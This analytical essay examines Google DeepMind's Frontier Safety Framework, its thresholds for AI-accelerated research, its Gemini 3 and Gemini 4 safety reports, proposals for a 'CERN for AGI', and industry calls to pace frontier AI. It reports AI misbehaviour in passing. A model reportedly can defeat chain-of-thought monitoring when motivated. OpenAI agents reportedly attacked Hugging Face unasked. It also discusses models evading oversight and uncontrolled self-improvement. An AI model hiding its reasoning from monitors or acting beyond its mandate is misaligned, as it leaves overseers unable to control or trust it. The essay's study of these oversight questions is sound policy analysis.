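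Shah and colleagues drew practical conclusions without knowing *r*. They wanted safety measures that developers could put in place at short notice, and they expected AI to take over some of the safety work because people alone might be too slow to keep up. This is sensible, but handing safety research to AI is itself a step in automating AI research, and people then have to trust the systems that do it.

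The technical plan does not address the race between labs. Axios noted that the researchers sorted the dangers into four main areas: deliberate misuse by people; misalignment, which means AI acting against its developers' intentions; honest mistakes; and "structural" risks, which arise from the way many people, companies and AI systems interact, with nobody clearly at fault. A race between labs is a structural risk, and the plan covers only misuse and misalignment.

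It is, in any case, a research programme. Google's promises are in a different document.

### The Frontier Safety Framework, from 2024 to 2026

In May 2024, the lab published the first version of its *Frontier Safety Framework*, which listed machine-learning research and development as one of four areas in which AI might become dangerous. It set thresholds for AI that speeds up AI research, two years before Hassabis spoke of the soft version. Google DeepMind (2024) called the framework exploratory, described the risks as "beyond the reach of present-day models", and hoped to have the framework fully working by early 2025.

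It has revised the framework three times:

| Version | Date | Main change for AI research |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 17 May 2024 | Names AI research as a risk area, with autonomy, biosecurity and cybersecurity |
| 2.0 | 4 February 2025 | Recommends a security level for each threshold |
| 3.0 | 22 September 2025 | Extends safety reviews to large-scale use inside Google |
| 3.1 | 17 April 2026 | Combines AI research with misalignment and adds a lower threshold for models that can evade oversight |

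In the second version, Google DeepMind (2025) recommended particularly high security for models that reach the research thresholds. At the end of July 2026, version 3.1 was still the latest that Google DeepMind listed.

Over these revisions the framework became longer and, in some places, vaguer. Version 1.0 gave tripling the pace of algorithmic progress as an example of a significant acceleration of research. It also set a target of evaluating models each time their effective computing power had grown sixfold and after every three months of fine-tuning. Version 3.1 omits these figures.

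### The two research thresholds

Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) sets two critical capability levels for AI research. These are levels of ability at which a model could contribute to severe harm unless somebody adds protections.

A model reaches "acceleration level 1" when Google or others have used it to speed up AI development, "resulting in AI progress substantially accelerating from historical rates". On a literal reading, a model can reach this level only after the acceleration has begun. To offset this, Google sets "alert thresholds" a little earlier, which are supposed to give warning that a model may reach the level before the next full assessment.

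Somebody also has to decide what counts as "substantially" and estimate how fast AI would have progressed without the model. Progress may speed up because companies bought more chips or hired more researchers. If yearly progress and computing power both doubled, the model's contribution could be large or close to nothing.

"Automation level 1" is a higher threshold. A model reaches it if it "can fully automate the work of any team of researchers at Google" that is trying to improve AI, at roughly the same total cost. "Any team" most naturally means every such team, which would make this close to a closed loop in the lab. On a looser reading, one fully automated team would be enough, and Google would reach the threshold much earlier.

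The word "fully" also makes the automation level harder to reach. A model that did 99% of every team's job would not qualify, although it could make research many times faster. It ought to reach the acceleration level instead, which is presumably why Google has both. A model that could replace every team at ten times the cost wouldn't reach the automation level either. Costs can fall quickly, so Google might have little time between a demonstration that was too expensive to count and one that counted.

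Google assesses these thresholds differently from its others. For weapons or cyberattacks, it has to allow for outsiders who try harder than its own testers to get dangerous work out of a model. It doesn't expect anyone to try harder than Google to make Gemini good at AI research, so it may use evidence about its own progress as well as tests. This argument is fair, and the evidence probably gives a truer picture than any test could. But outsiders can't check the evidence because it is inside the company.

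### What follows when a model reaches one

If a model reaches an alert threshold, Google promises to analyse how close the model is to the critical level and to draw up a response plan. The plan may be to add protections, or to move the alert threshold if Google judges the risk acceptable and the critical level still distant.

One of the two kinds of protection is security measures, which keep anyone from stealing or altering the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. Google recommends security level 3 for the acceleration level, on a scale from RAND, an American research organisation. This includes measures to stop anyone from gaining access alone. For the automation level it recommends level 4, which adds isolation of the weights and stronger protection of data centres. Google explains that a thief with such a model and enough computing power could quickly reach abilities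 well beyond the model's, and that this "could be catastrophic".

Deployment measures apply to the use of the model and include restricting what it can do, monitoring it, auditing it and training it to behave well. Google must also write a safety case, an argument with evidence that it has reduced the risk of severe harm to an acceptable level. An internal body must accept that argument before Google deploys the model.

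Self-improvement would happen in internal deployment, because a lab can use a model to build its successor without releasing anything. In September 2025 Google DeepMind (2025) extended its safety case reviews to large-scale internal use of models that reach the research thresholds. Version 3.1 of the framework covers "high-risk internal deployments", and Google's examples are building internal security infrastructure and "automating ML R&D". Google has therefore promised not to let a model that has crossed one of the research thresholds automate AI research until the internal body has approved that use.

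However, Google's rules require the formal assessment only before a new frontier model's first external deployment. Google says it manages risk throughout development and may test earlier, but it has not fixed a date by which it must assess a model that employees are already using. If researchers work with a model for four months before its release, most of its effect on the next model may come before the assessment that would have restricted it. The alert thresholds are meant to prevent this, but they will work only if Google set them early enough.

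The second gap is that Google requires deployment measures for external use and high-risk internal use, but "not further development". It may keep training a model that has reached a critical level, or start on a bigger one, as long as it considers the security adequate. Separating development from deployment makes sense when people do the training, but when the model does it, the same activity is both further development and a high-risk deployment. The stricter rule ought to apply then, but Google hasn't said so explicitly.

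### How much Google left to its own judgement

Google's own framework requires it to assess each new frontier model before general release, weigh the remaining risk, prepare a safety case if the model reaches a critical level, and obtain approval from an internal body. Small, low-risk releases to trusted testers can skip the assessment if that body agrees. Google must also review the framework at least once a year. It does not promise to stop training at any given level of ability, and it sets no numerical limit on acceptable risk.

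The procedure leaves much to the judgment of the people who apply it. Google states that its assessments will often involve "some level of subjective analysis" and that protections should balance safety with innovation. It may wait until a model has reached a threshold before deciding which protections to use. The final decision belongs to "the appropriate governance function", which Google doesn't identify. Google aims to inform governments if a model at a critical level poses an "unmitigated and material risk" to public safety, which leaves Google to judge whether a risk meets that description.

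frontierrisk, in *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, welcomed the new lower thresholds and the tighter security but found the governance section thin, with too much reliance on internal judgement and too little outside accountability. The criticism is fair. In the company's defence, nobody knows how to measure these risks well, and a rigid rule based on a bad measure could be worse than an honest judgement. That defence would be stronger if outsiders could see who made the judgement and on what evidence.

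Google also writes in the framework that its protections would reduce the risk to society "only if all relevant organizations provide similar levels of protection". For the automation level, it says the whole field must adopt security level 4.

This describes the problem correctly. If three labs have equally dangerous models and only one secures its model, a thief will target the other two. But Google also built this idea into its own obligations, which allow it to judge its security adequate, even below the recommended level, if that security matches or exceeds what others apply to similar models. Suppose Google and a rival both have models at the acceleration level and both use security level 2. Google can cite the rival's security to justify staying at level 2, and the rival can do the same if it has a similar clause. Neither has to move to level 3 first, even if both would prefer that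 everyone use it.

In deployment decisions, when Google judges whether a model might help people build weapons, it may consider that other companies already offer similar models with weaker safeguards. The framework doesn't list this factor for the research thresholds, so under its text, a rival's careless use of AI in its own research would not make Google's use more acceptable.

### What Google found in Gemini 3 and Gemini 4

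Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) covered AI research alongside weapons, cybersecurity and harmful manipulation. Google concluded that Gemini 3 Pro had not reached either threshold for AI research.

The main test was RE-Bench, a set of seven research-engineering tasks from METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models. One task is to speed up a program that fine-tunes a language model. On each task, the starting code scores 0 and an expert's reference solution scores 1. Gemini 3 Pro averaged 1.04, roughly matching the experts' solutions. Its successor, Gemini 3.1 Pro, averaged 1.27. It cut the fine-tuning program's running time from 300 seconds to 47, compared with 94 for the expert's solution. Google still placed Gemini 3.1 Pro below the alert thresholds.

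A model can beat an expert on RE-Bench's AI research tasks and still be below the threshold for accelerating AI research. RE-Bench gives the model a problem and a way to score solutions, as AlphaEvolve's users do, and METR designed each task so that a person could attempt it in a working day. A research project takes weeks or months, and someone has to decide what is worth trying. A low score would have been good evidence that a model can't speed up research much, but once models score above 1, the test leaves that question open and offers little reassurance.

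By the time of Gemini 4, Google had added a broader assessment. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), published in October, includes a "holistic assessment" of AI research, which found that "there is no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D" and that some components of the work "are getting automated, but humans remain involved". Both findings can be true because, by Amdahl's law, the steps that people still carry out limit how much automation can speed up the whole process.

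The AI blogger thezvi, in *Gemini 4 Argon*, counted 217 pages in the report. That is a great improvement on the spring of 2025, when Fortune (2025) reported that the safety documentation for Gemini 2.5 Pro was missing. He still found the report frustrating because he often could not tell what a score meant, and he noticed that Google chose its comparisons so that Argon always won. He thinks broad assessments work well in a company with a strong safety culture and fail completely in one that only wants to look safe. The report has separate sections on independent testing for weapons, cyberattacks and manipulation, but none for AI research, where Google relies most on evidence that only Google has.

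Google did not include AI research among the thresholds it said it could no longer rule out. It was less sure about the dangers of misuse in cyberattacks and biology, and about the new lower threshold for "stealth and situational awareness". A model reaches that threshold if it understands its own situation and can get around basic oversight well enough that Google "cannot rule out the model significantly undermining human control". Google could not rule out that Argon was approaching this threshold without added protections.

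This threshold is separate from self-improvement but bears on it, because the second finding is reassuring only if the humans who "remain involved" can see what the model is doing. Google relies heavily on monitoring Argon's chain of thought, the text in which it reasons before it acts. It avoids training Argon against those monitors because the model might learn to hide its reasoning. According to thezvi, Argon's reasoning is readable by default, but the model can often defeat the monitoring when it has a motive to, though it then does somewhat worse on hard tasks. That drop in performance offers some protection, since work on a successor would involve many hard tasks, but it would offer less if later models could hide their reasoning and still do well.

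Kavukcuoglu's remark in November that recursive self-improvement had driven Gemini's recent leap seems to conflict with the October report's first finding. By the wording of acceleration level 1, he came close to saying that Google had crossed that threshold. Both the remark and the finding could be true if the leap was no larger than earlier ones, or if he was thinking of newer work than the report covered. It seems most likely that he used a grand term for the partial automation that the report describes. Under version 1.0, one could have asked him specifically whether algorithmic progress had tripled.

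## What would a CERN for AGI be?

Google's safety framework depends on other labs taking similar precautions, and Google can't force them to. Hassabis has long favoured a more drastic answer, in which rival labs finish AGI together. He calls this a CERN for AGI, after the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, where scientists from many countries share machines that few of those countries could afford alone.

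He made his public case for the idea in short interview remarks between 2023 and 2026. The remarks don't all describe the same institution.

### From studying safety to building AGI

Hassabis gave the *Guardian* an interview in October 2023, about a week before the British government's AI safety summit at Bletchley Park. According to IBTimes UK's *Google DeepMind Chief Believes AI Risk Is Similar To Climate Crisis*, he wanted governments to begin with a body like the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC). He also hoped for a CERN for AI safety and an equivalent of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA).

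A CERN for AI *safety* is a fairly modest proposal, because Google, OpenAI and Anthropic could go on competing while an international laboratory studied how to make their systems safe. But in August 2024, on Google DeepMind's podcast, Hassabis said he still thought a CERN for AI was the best path for the final few years of the AGI project. Under that plan, the laboratory would build AGI itself. The word "still" suggests he had held this view for some time, so perhaps he had only become more open about it.

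In early 2025 he described a three-part structure: a CERN for research, an agency for inspection, and something like the United Nations to decide how the world should use the results. *AGI by 2035?* (Ibon, 2025) reports the first two parts without quoting him. The third is less well documented, but the plan needs it because neither researchers nor inspectors have any special right to decide what AGI is for.

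That April he told TIME that international standards and cooperation kept him up at night. In the interview, *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI in the Military* (Perrigo, 2025), he said he wanted countries, companies and researchers to cooperate "as we get towards the final steps of AGI".

Hassabis gave his fullest description at Davos in January 2026, when Emily Chang of Bloomberg asked whether he would support a pause if every other lab agreed to one. He replied that he had always dreamed that the best minds would collaborate as AGI came close and "do the final steps in a very rigorous scientific way". Philosophers, social scientists and economists would help work out what people wanted from the technology. The writer Robert Wright quoted the answer in his newsletter, which New Savanna's *Hassabis on the future of AI* (2026) reproduces.

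By then, events were making the joint development he hoped for less likely. At Stanford in May, he said he would have chosen it if he had had a magic wand. In July, in his essay *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, he wrote that people could manage the technical risks only if they gave themselves enough time and space, and admitted that "we aren't doing that". In the same essay, he proposed a US standards body as a first step towards international standards, but did not mention a CERN.

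### What he would borrow from each institution

The four models do very different jobs:

| Institution | What it does now | What its AI counterpart would do |
|---|---|---|
| IPCC | Reviews published research and tells governments what is known about climate change | Assess what AI systems can do and how dangerous they are |
| CERN | Runs large shared machines on which scientists do experiments | Carry out safety research and, in the later versions, build AGI |
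| IAEA | Inspects nuclear sites to check that nobody diverts material to weapons | Check AI projects, including any outside the joint one |
| United Nations | Gives governments a place to negotiate and, in the Security Council, to make binding decisions | Decide how to use and share AGI |

They also need very different powers. A scientific panel needs little more than experts' time, but inspectors need to enter other people's buildings, which requires governments' consent. A political body needs a way to settle disputes. In the Security Council, any of the five permanent members can block a decision, including the United States and China, the leading countries in AI. If an AI council copied that rule, it could act only when both agreed.

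Of these parts, governments have come closest to creating the panel. At Bletchley they backed an international scientific report on AI, chaired by Yoshua Bengio, and in August 2025 the UN General Assembly agreed to set up its own scientific panel.

Hassabis's comparison with climate change also shows how little a panel can guarantee. He complained to the *Guardian* that the world had taken too long to respond to global warming, but the IPCC had existed for 35 years by then. In the TIME interview he doubted that people would ever act together on climate quickly enough, and he hoped that AI would supply the technology to solve it instead. Yet his approach to AI requires the same sort of collective action within a few years.

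### Four institutions from a 2023 paper

Three months before the *Guardian* interview, *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) had examined similar ideas in much more detail. Three of its eleven authors worked at Google DeepMind, including Allan Dafoe. Bengio and Miles Brundage, then at OpenAI, were also authors. The paper describes four possible institutions and frankly discusses the weaknesses of each.

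A *Commission on Frontier AI* would be the AI equivalent of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC). Its experts would try to establish what is known about the opportunities and risks. The IPCC's most recent assessment at the time had 234 authors from 66 countries and drew on 14,000 papers. There was far less research on the risks of advanced AI, so a commission would have less evidence to help it resist political pressure. Inviting more countries would make its findings more legitimate but harder to agree on.

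The inspection agency corresponds to what Ho and colleagues call an *Advanced AI Governance Organization*. It would set safety standards, help governments apply them and perhaps check whether governments complied. International standards usually take a long time to write, whereas a frontier model can be out of date within a year. Countries would also need a reason to join, and Ho and colleagues suggest one based on aviation. Countries can close their airspace to flights from places that lack international safety certification, and they could similarly refuse to import AI from uncertified places.

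A *Frontier AI Collaborative* would buy or build advanced AI and give access to countries that could not otherwise get it, much as Gavi, the vaccine alliance, does with vaccines. It might also use its systems to protect everyone, for example by repairing weaknesses in important software. But an AI good enough to defend against dangerous AI would probably be dangerous in the wrong hands, and sharing it more widely would give thieves more chances to steal it.

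The fourth institution, an *AI Safety Project*, is the one Ho and colleagues modelled on CERN. It would bring leading researchers together and give them a great deal of computing power and access to the companies' best models. They would work on making AI reliable and hard to misuse, but would not build the next frontier model.

Even this limited version could fail in two ways. It might take safety researchers away from the labs building the dangerous systems. Companies might also refuse to let the project near their models, because a visitor could copy the weights or learn how to reproduce them. Ho and colleagues suggest letting researchers hold posts at both a lab and the project. They also point out that outsiders can test a model for dangerous behaviour without having its weights. Research into what happens inside a model needs the weights, but an older and less sensitive model may be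 good enough.

In October 2023, Hassabis wanted something close to the Safety Project. The institution he described in January 2026 would also have to do the collaborative's job of building advanced AI, and he would want inspectors to check on everyone outside it. Ho and colleagues thought that one institution could combine several functions, but it would then face all the difficulties at once. A safety laboratory that struggles to get access to a company's best model will find it even harder to get the company to hand the model over.

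### How a frontier lab differs from CERN

CERN has about 25 member states, nearly all of them European. Each has one vote on the governing council and pays according to its national income. Neither the United States nor China is a member, although scientists from both take part in experiments. Copying CERN's membership would leave out the United States and China, and a CERN for AGI would be pointless without them.

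The budgets differ just as much. CERN spends well over a billion Swiss francs a year, and Alphabet alone planned more than a hundred times as much capital spending for 2026. Not all of that is for AI, but governments would still have to spend far more on AGI than they ever have on particle physics. Otherwise, they would have to get most of the money and equipment from the companies, which would then expect a large say in the project.

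CERN's founding convention bars work for military purposes and requires the laboratory to publish its results or make them generally available. Its members lose little by accepting these terms, because competitors can't sell a discovery like the Higgs boson and no one can make a weapon from CERN's data. A frontier model's weights are worth billions and could do catastrophic harm in the wrong hands, so a CERN for AGI would have to guard its main result instead of publishing it.

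Timing could be a bigger obstacle than either. Delegates passed the first formal resolution to create CERN in December 1951, and its first accelerator started in 1957. On the same schedule, an AI project begun at the end of 2026 would be ready in 2032, by which time Hassabis expects somebody to have built AGI. Governments can move faster in an emergency, and an AI project could start with existing data centres, but setting one up in time would still take remarkable diplomacy.

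Supporters could make more of CERN's use of two competing teams. When the laboratory announced the Higgs boson in 2012, it had evidence from both ATLAS and CMS, each with its own detector. The teams competed hard, but neither could gain by selling an unfinished result. A joint AGI project could keep two teams for the same reason, so that each had the knowledge and the motive to find the other's mistakes.

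### A worked-out version

Brundage left OpenAI in 2024 and soon afterwards published the most detailed version of the idea. Brundage, in *My recent lecture at Berkeley*, describes a coalition of companies and countries that grows slowly and works in four overlapping stages:

1. They design secure chips and data centres together, and build them. The aim is the highest of RAND's five levels of security, one above what Google recommends for a model that could automate its research teams.
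2. They pool their work on safety. Companies attack each other's models to find weaknesses, agree on one set of rules for training more powerful systems, and ask the public how much risk is acceptable.
3. They combine computing power, engineers and trade secrets to take one system, or a few, well beyond human intelligence.
4. They share the benefits with the world, mainly through remote access and weaker versions of the system.

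Brundage deliberately puts security first, because if the companies pooled their secrets before securing them, a single thief could take everything. He also wants to divide up knowledge of the algorithms so that no individual can leak all of it, though he worries that too much secrecy would destroy outsiders' trust. He tries to keep the weights secret and the organisation open, with strong protection for whistleblowers and clear rules on who can change the AI's behaviour. That distinction is sensible, but a laboratory that hides its algorithms from some of its own scientists is very different from CERN.

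Companies could join gradually. One might contribute 1% of its computing power, a second might match it, and the first might then go to 3%. They could also sign an agreement that takes effect only once enough companies have signed. A company could then join without having to trust the others to follow, which addresses the prisoners' dilemma that Hassabis described at Stanford.

A CERN for AGI would not necessarily slow AI down. Brundage expects progress to speed up in the third stage, partly because the project would move computing power from automated safety research to automated capabilities research. The collaboration would be running its own self-improvement loop, but with better security and more people checking the work. This fits Hassabis's position that the danger lies in an uncontrolled loop. The plan would do little to reassure people who think the loop itself is too dangerous.

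### How much time it would buy

Brundage thinks the main safety benefit is a long lead, because a project far ahead of everyone else can stop to fix a problem without being overtaken. The size of that lead would depend partly on how quickly AI gets cheaper. Ho and colleagues cite research suggesting that the cost of training a model of a given ability falls about tenfold every two years.

Suppose that the joint project can spend *R* times as much on a training run as its strongest outside rival. The rival can afford the same model once the cost has fallen by a factor of *R*, which gives the project a lead, in years, of

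2 × log₁₀ *R*

With twice its rival's budget, the project would be about seven months ahead. If five of six equally funded labs merged, they would be 17 months ahead of the sixth. A four-year lead would require a hundred times the rival's budget.

This is a crude estimate. It assumes that the rival can buy the same chips and knows the same techniques, so the lead would be longer if the project kept its discoveries secret and shorter if the rival stole them. The cost figures are also old, and a faster fall in costs would shorten the lead. But the estimate does show that who stays out matters a great deal. A merger of all the American labs would end the race between those companies, but if China had half their resources, the merged project could stop for only seven months before China caught up. The merger might even make the race with China worse if the Chinese government saw it as an attempt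 to win.

A lead may not help at all against some dangers. Brundage concedes that AI with a certain level of ability, such as being able to design a new biological weapon, might be dangerous however much better the leading system is. He thinks the project's own AI could help build defences before others reached that level. For engineered diseases, people would have to turn the AI's good advice into working defences all over the world, which is much slower than training a model.

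### Who would own the result

Hassabis has not settled who would own the models, and Brundage explicitly leaves the commercial arrangements to others. Ho and colleagues point to CERN's practice for commercially valuable inventions, which member states could own jointly or license cheaply. That works well for a new type of magnet, but AGI could be worth more than all the companies that helped to make it.

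If an international body owned the weights, it could license the same system to Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, which would then compete on products and price. Google would probably do fairly well because it has a search engine, phones and office software. A company that sells little except access to its own models would lose its main advantage, and its shareholders would presumably want compensation.

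The companies could instead keep their own models and lend them to the project. They would be much more willing to join on those terms, but each would still own a possible AGI and have a reason to leave when its own model pulled ahead, which is when the project would be most needed.

Brundage wants to leave existing companies in place and limit the project to the most capable systems. He says companies might join to avoid harsher regulation or nationalisation, or because they came to think it was right. He also admits some versions of a CERN for AI could make AI companies' shares collapse. If the companies expect to make their money from the most capable systems, keeping only less advanced AI would be worth less to them than it might seem.

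The project would also concentrate power in whoever controlled it. Brundage proposes keeping the AI in one place but spreading the decisions among many people. The biggest decisions would need approval from more of the participants. Randomly chosen citizens would make some of them, partly because a country with a secret AI programme could otherwise use its vote to slow the project down while its own programme caught up. The idea is ingenious, but it is hard to imagine the US or Chinese government letting randomly chosen citizens decide what to do with a superhuman AI.

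### Finding a secret rival

AI inspectors would look for chips, which have far more innocent uses than the uranium and plutonium that nuclear inspectors look for. A data centre secretly training a forbidden model may look the same from outside as one answering search queries, so inspectors would have to find out what its computers were doing.

Ho and colleagues think this might be possible for the largest training runs, because those need many specialised chips, which only a few countries make. Brundage suggests fitting chips with location trackers and identity numbers that nobody can alter. Inspectors could also watch for groups of scientists who suddenly stop publishing. Governments would continue to spy on each other.

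A country that admits inspectors may give away secrets to its adversaries. Ho and colleagues hope automated monitoring could check a training run without revealing its details, but the technology would have to convince governments that expect each other to cheat. Ho and colleagues note that negotiations over how to verify the Biological Weapons Convention failed, and germs are at least as easy to hide as software.

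Monitoring would also get harder every year. At the rate that Ho and colleagues cite, a model that costs $1 billion to train today would cost $10 million in four years. A billion-dollar project would be hard to hide, but thousands of organisations could afford to spend $10 million. Inspections could give the joint project some time to prepare, but they couldn't permanently prevent others from obtaining AI of a given capability.

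The United States proposed a similar arrangement for nuclear technology in 1946. Under the Baruch Plan, an international authority would have controlled the most dangerous nuclear activities. The United States would have kept its bombs until the controls were working, and the Soviet Union rejected the plan. Dafoe, who works at Google DeepMind, wrote a study of the plan with Waqar Zaidi.

Brundage accepts that his proposal might fail for similar reasons, but he sees two important differences. Private companies rather than an army are developing AI, so a peaceful start may be easier. The supply of advanced chips also depends on very few firms, above all the Dutch company ASML, which makes a machine that no one else can. Both advantages are likely to become weaker than they were when he wrote, because China is trying to build its own supply chain and governments are increasingly interested in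 the military uses of AI.

### Less and less hope of cooperation

Hassabis has grown more pessimistic about the politics of international cooperation. In February 2025 he discussed cooperation at the Paris summit, where the United States and Britain refused to sign the final statement. He said that rules for AI had to be international, but that agreeing on them seemed "very difficult for the world to do" and the example of climate change was not encouraging. Axios' *Google's Hassabis warns of AI race's hazards* adds that he had no specific plan for achieving cooperation.

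At the SXSW festival in London on 2 June 2025, he called international cooperation the most important thing but said that it looked difficult "in today's geopolitical context", according to The Star's *Google Deepmind CEO says global AI cooperation ‘difficult’*. He also asked for "smart, adaptable regulation". In Paris, 58 countries, including China, had called for closer coordination. The obstacle there had been the absence of the United States, where Google and its main rivals are based.

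By January 2026 he was calling cooperation "a little bit tricky at the moment", which understated the difficulty. His practical proposals now started on a smaller scale. The Next Web's *Demis Hassabis wants a Wall Street-style referee for AI* reports that he and Dario Amodei called for a US-led coalition at that year's meeting of the G7, the group of large industrial democracies.

Brundage would also begin with the United States, then bring in its closest intelligence allies and the countries that make chips and chip-making machines. But he thinks nobody can put off the question of China for long. Ho and colleagues warned in 2023 that a small club of friendly countries can decide quickly but then find it harder to persuade others to join. The project probably has to start with willing countries, but a club that excludes China is much more like one side in the race than like CERN.

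### What Google has offered

Wright thought Hassabis's answer at Davos was easy to give because nobody expected all the other labs to agree to a pause. The same doubt applies to his support for a CERN for AGI, which he risks very little by giving because his rivals and two hostile governments would have to approve the institution first.

In his statements about a CERN for AGI from 2023 to 2026, Hassabis never offered Google's models, staff or computing power. Such an offer would be one sign that the proposal was serious. He may have made one in private or on another occasion, but no such laboratory exists to receive chips, and he couldn't have promised Google's resources without Pichai's agreement.

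But Google could make a conditional offer without waiting for a treaty. Following Brundage's scheme, it could promise 1% of its computing power to joint safety research once three named rivals promised the same. If they refused, Google would keep its computing power, and everyone would know who had refused. Brundage suspects that competition law would prevent companies from pooling some of this work without special permission from governments, which Google could also request.

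## Would Google DeepMind slow down, and on what condition?

A lab that wants to slow down before AGI has to do it while AGI is still some way off. Hassabis's public estimates of how far off it is shrank quickly between the end of 2025 and the autumn of 2026. Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* gives three of them in order:

| When he spoke | His forecast | In calendar years |
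|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Five to ten years | End of 2030 to end of 2035 |
| May 2026 | Around 2030, possibly sooner | About 2029 to 2030 |
| October 2026 | Two to three years | Late 2028 to late 2029 |

He may have changed his mind less than these figures suggest. At Davos in January 2026, Minton Beddoes reminded him that a year earlier he had given AGI a 50% chance by the end of the decade, and he said he was still on about the same timeline. The 50% figure doesn't quite fit with "five to ten years", a range that only begins at the end of 2030. If that figure was closer to what he believed, his central guess has moved by only a year or so. He has clearly dropped the slow scenario, in which AGI might not arrive until 2035.

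On his latest forecast, an extra year matters a great deal, because it would lengthen a two-year wait by half but a ten-year wait by only a tenth. The forecast also leaves little time to arrange a slowdown. If governments took three years to negotiate one, AGI would probably arrive before they finished.

### The hunger strike and the question at Davos

In September 2025 Michaël Trazzi, a former AI safety researcher, went on hunger strike outside Google DeepMind's office in London, and Denys Sheremet joined him. They wanted Hassabis to say publicly that the lab would stop developing frontier models if the other leading AI companies agreed to stop too. Guido Reichstadter, who was fasting outside Anthropic's office in San Francisco, wanted that company to stop regardless of what its rivals did.

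The London demand was much easier to grant. Google would have had to stop only if its main rivals did, so it wouldn't have fallen behind them. Hassabis didn't make the statement, and the two men ended their strike that month.

Four months later at Davos, Emily Chang asked him about a pause on nearly the same condition, that every other lab would join. He said he thought he would support it. This is the closest he has come to what Trazzi wanted, but he said only what he would favour, though he was chief executive at the time and could have said what Google DeepMind would do. He didn't say which companies would have to agree, how long the pause would last, or whether it would cover training, releases or automated research. Taken literally, the condition would not be met if even one small company anywhere in the world refused to join.

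On the panel with Amodei that week, Hassabis asked for less. He thought it might be good to have "a bit of a slightly slower pace" than even he was predicting, so that society could get things right, but that this would require some coordination, according to the World Economic Forum transcript. Shortly before Davos, he had told Albergotti (2026), in *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis and the paradox of AI progress*, that "it may be a good thing that it's not as fast". He was talking about shortages of components such as memory chips, and about companies that no longer publish their research. A shortage that affects every lab doesn't put any of them behind, so this slowdown is easy to welcome.

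Amodei said on the panel that he preferred Hassabis's longer timeline to his own. Minton Beddoes pointed out that he could just slow down. Amodei replied that geopolitical adversaries were building the same technology at a similar pace, and that it was very hard to make an enforceable agreement with them. If the United States stopped selling chips to China, he said, the competition would be "between me and Demis", and he was very confident the two of them could work that out. Eight months later he was still looking for a way to slow down.

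### What Hassabis endorsed in September 2026

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) called on AI companies to improve their models' capabilities more slowly. One reason he gave was that AI had been advancing much faster since about that summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. The other was that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked the AI company Hugging Face without being asked to. He feared that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm with similar faults could take over the entire internet.

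He proposed three steps:

1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators continuing access, much like an employee's, so that they can check whether it keeps its safety promises.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with their governments' help.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as anyone can verify compliance.

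Amodei used "pacing" to mean that companies should take long enough to make their models safe, and that outsiders should confirm it. He did not ask anyone to stop training. He thought a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers of stronger ones. He now believed that even an extra year or two before models reached critical abilities could greatly reduce the risk.

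He published the essay on the morning of 12 September. Berkowitz (2026) reports in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that Elon Musk endorsed it within an hour and Altman by early afternoon. Hassabis followed at 7 p.m. US Eastern time, writing that the essay "points towards the right path forward" and that "the details need working through". He added that this was why he had recently proposed a standards body for the industry.

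Google had not backed a pause, although Río Negro headlined its report *Google respaldó una pausa en la inteligencia artificial* ("Google backed a pause in artificial intelligence"). Amodei had not proposed one. Hassabis had stopped running the lab five weeks earlier, so his post did not commit Kavukcuoglu or Pichai to anything.

Infobae's *Los cuatro jefes de la IA ya coinciden en frenar* (2026) noted the next day that the four leaders had not agreed on the same plan. Amodei would put the inspectors inside the company, while Hassabis would put them in an outside body that could also coordinate a slowdown. A lab could accept both proposals.

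Hassabis's short post also does not make clear whether he thought labs should slow the development of AI capabilities or only their release. Amodei wanted to slow development. Observer's *Dario Amodei Wants to Pace A.I* (2026), an opinion piece, argues that labs should keep developing at full speed and slow only the release, as drug companies test new medicines before selling them. That would protect the public from a dangerous product but do very little about a self-improving loop, which can run on unreleased models. At Davos, Hassabis had spoken of minimum safety standards "for deployment", which is closer to Observer's position.

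Two months later, Amodei (2026) was more specific in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, outlining a law with five elements, including speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement. Kavukcuoglu promised that same month to keep some human supervision, but that promise doesn't include a speed limit.

### What Google has and hasn't committed to

Amodei committed Anthropic to embedded evaluators immediately, and Altman said OpenAI would do the same. Hassabis did not commit Google DeepMind, according to Infobae, and Google does not appear to have done so since. In December, Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, credited the commitment to Anthropic "and then" OpenAI. Mowshowitz, who blogs as thezvi, had closely examined Google's safety report on Gemini 4 Argon, so he would probably have noticed if Google had made the same promise.

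Google did sign the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement on internal controls and outside auditors, as NDTV Profit reported that September. Amodei counts the accord as support for steps similar to his first step. But OpenAI's example suggests that a company can honour the accord by doing much less. On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four independent assessors and presented this as fulfilling the accord. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of assessors but found that the agreements gave them less than the employee-level access Altman had promised.

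Google has tried a different kind of outside testing. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) announced a pilot in August, about two weeks before Amodei's essay. Usually, either the tester shows the company its test questions, which the company could then train on, or the company gives the tester its model, which the tester could leak. Double-blind evaluation is meant to avoid both risks by running the test in a cryptographically secured environment that keeps the questions secret from the company and the model secret from the tester.

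That would make test scores more trustworthy, but embedded evaluators would examine more than test scores. Charnock and colleagues at GovAI, the centre that Dafoe founded, point out in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* that many risks depend on how a company uses its models internally. They want evaluators to examine how a lab monitors its own agents, what those agents have permission to do, and whether the model is aligned. Benchmarks can't show what permissions Google gives an agent that is helping to train the next Gemini. Google already says that its own internal evidence is the best guide to whether AI is speeding up its research, so an embedded evaluator would learn the most from that evidence.

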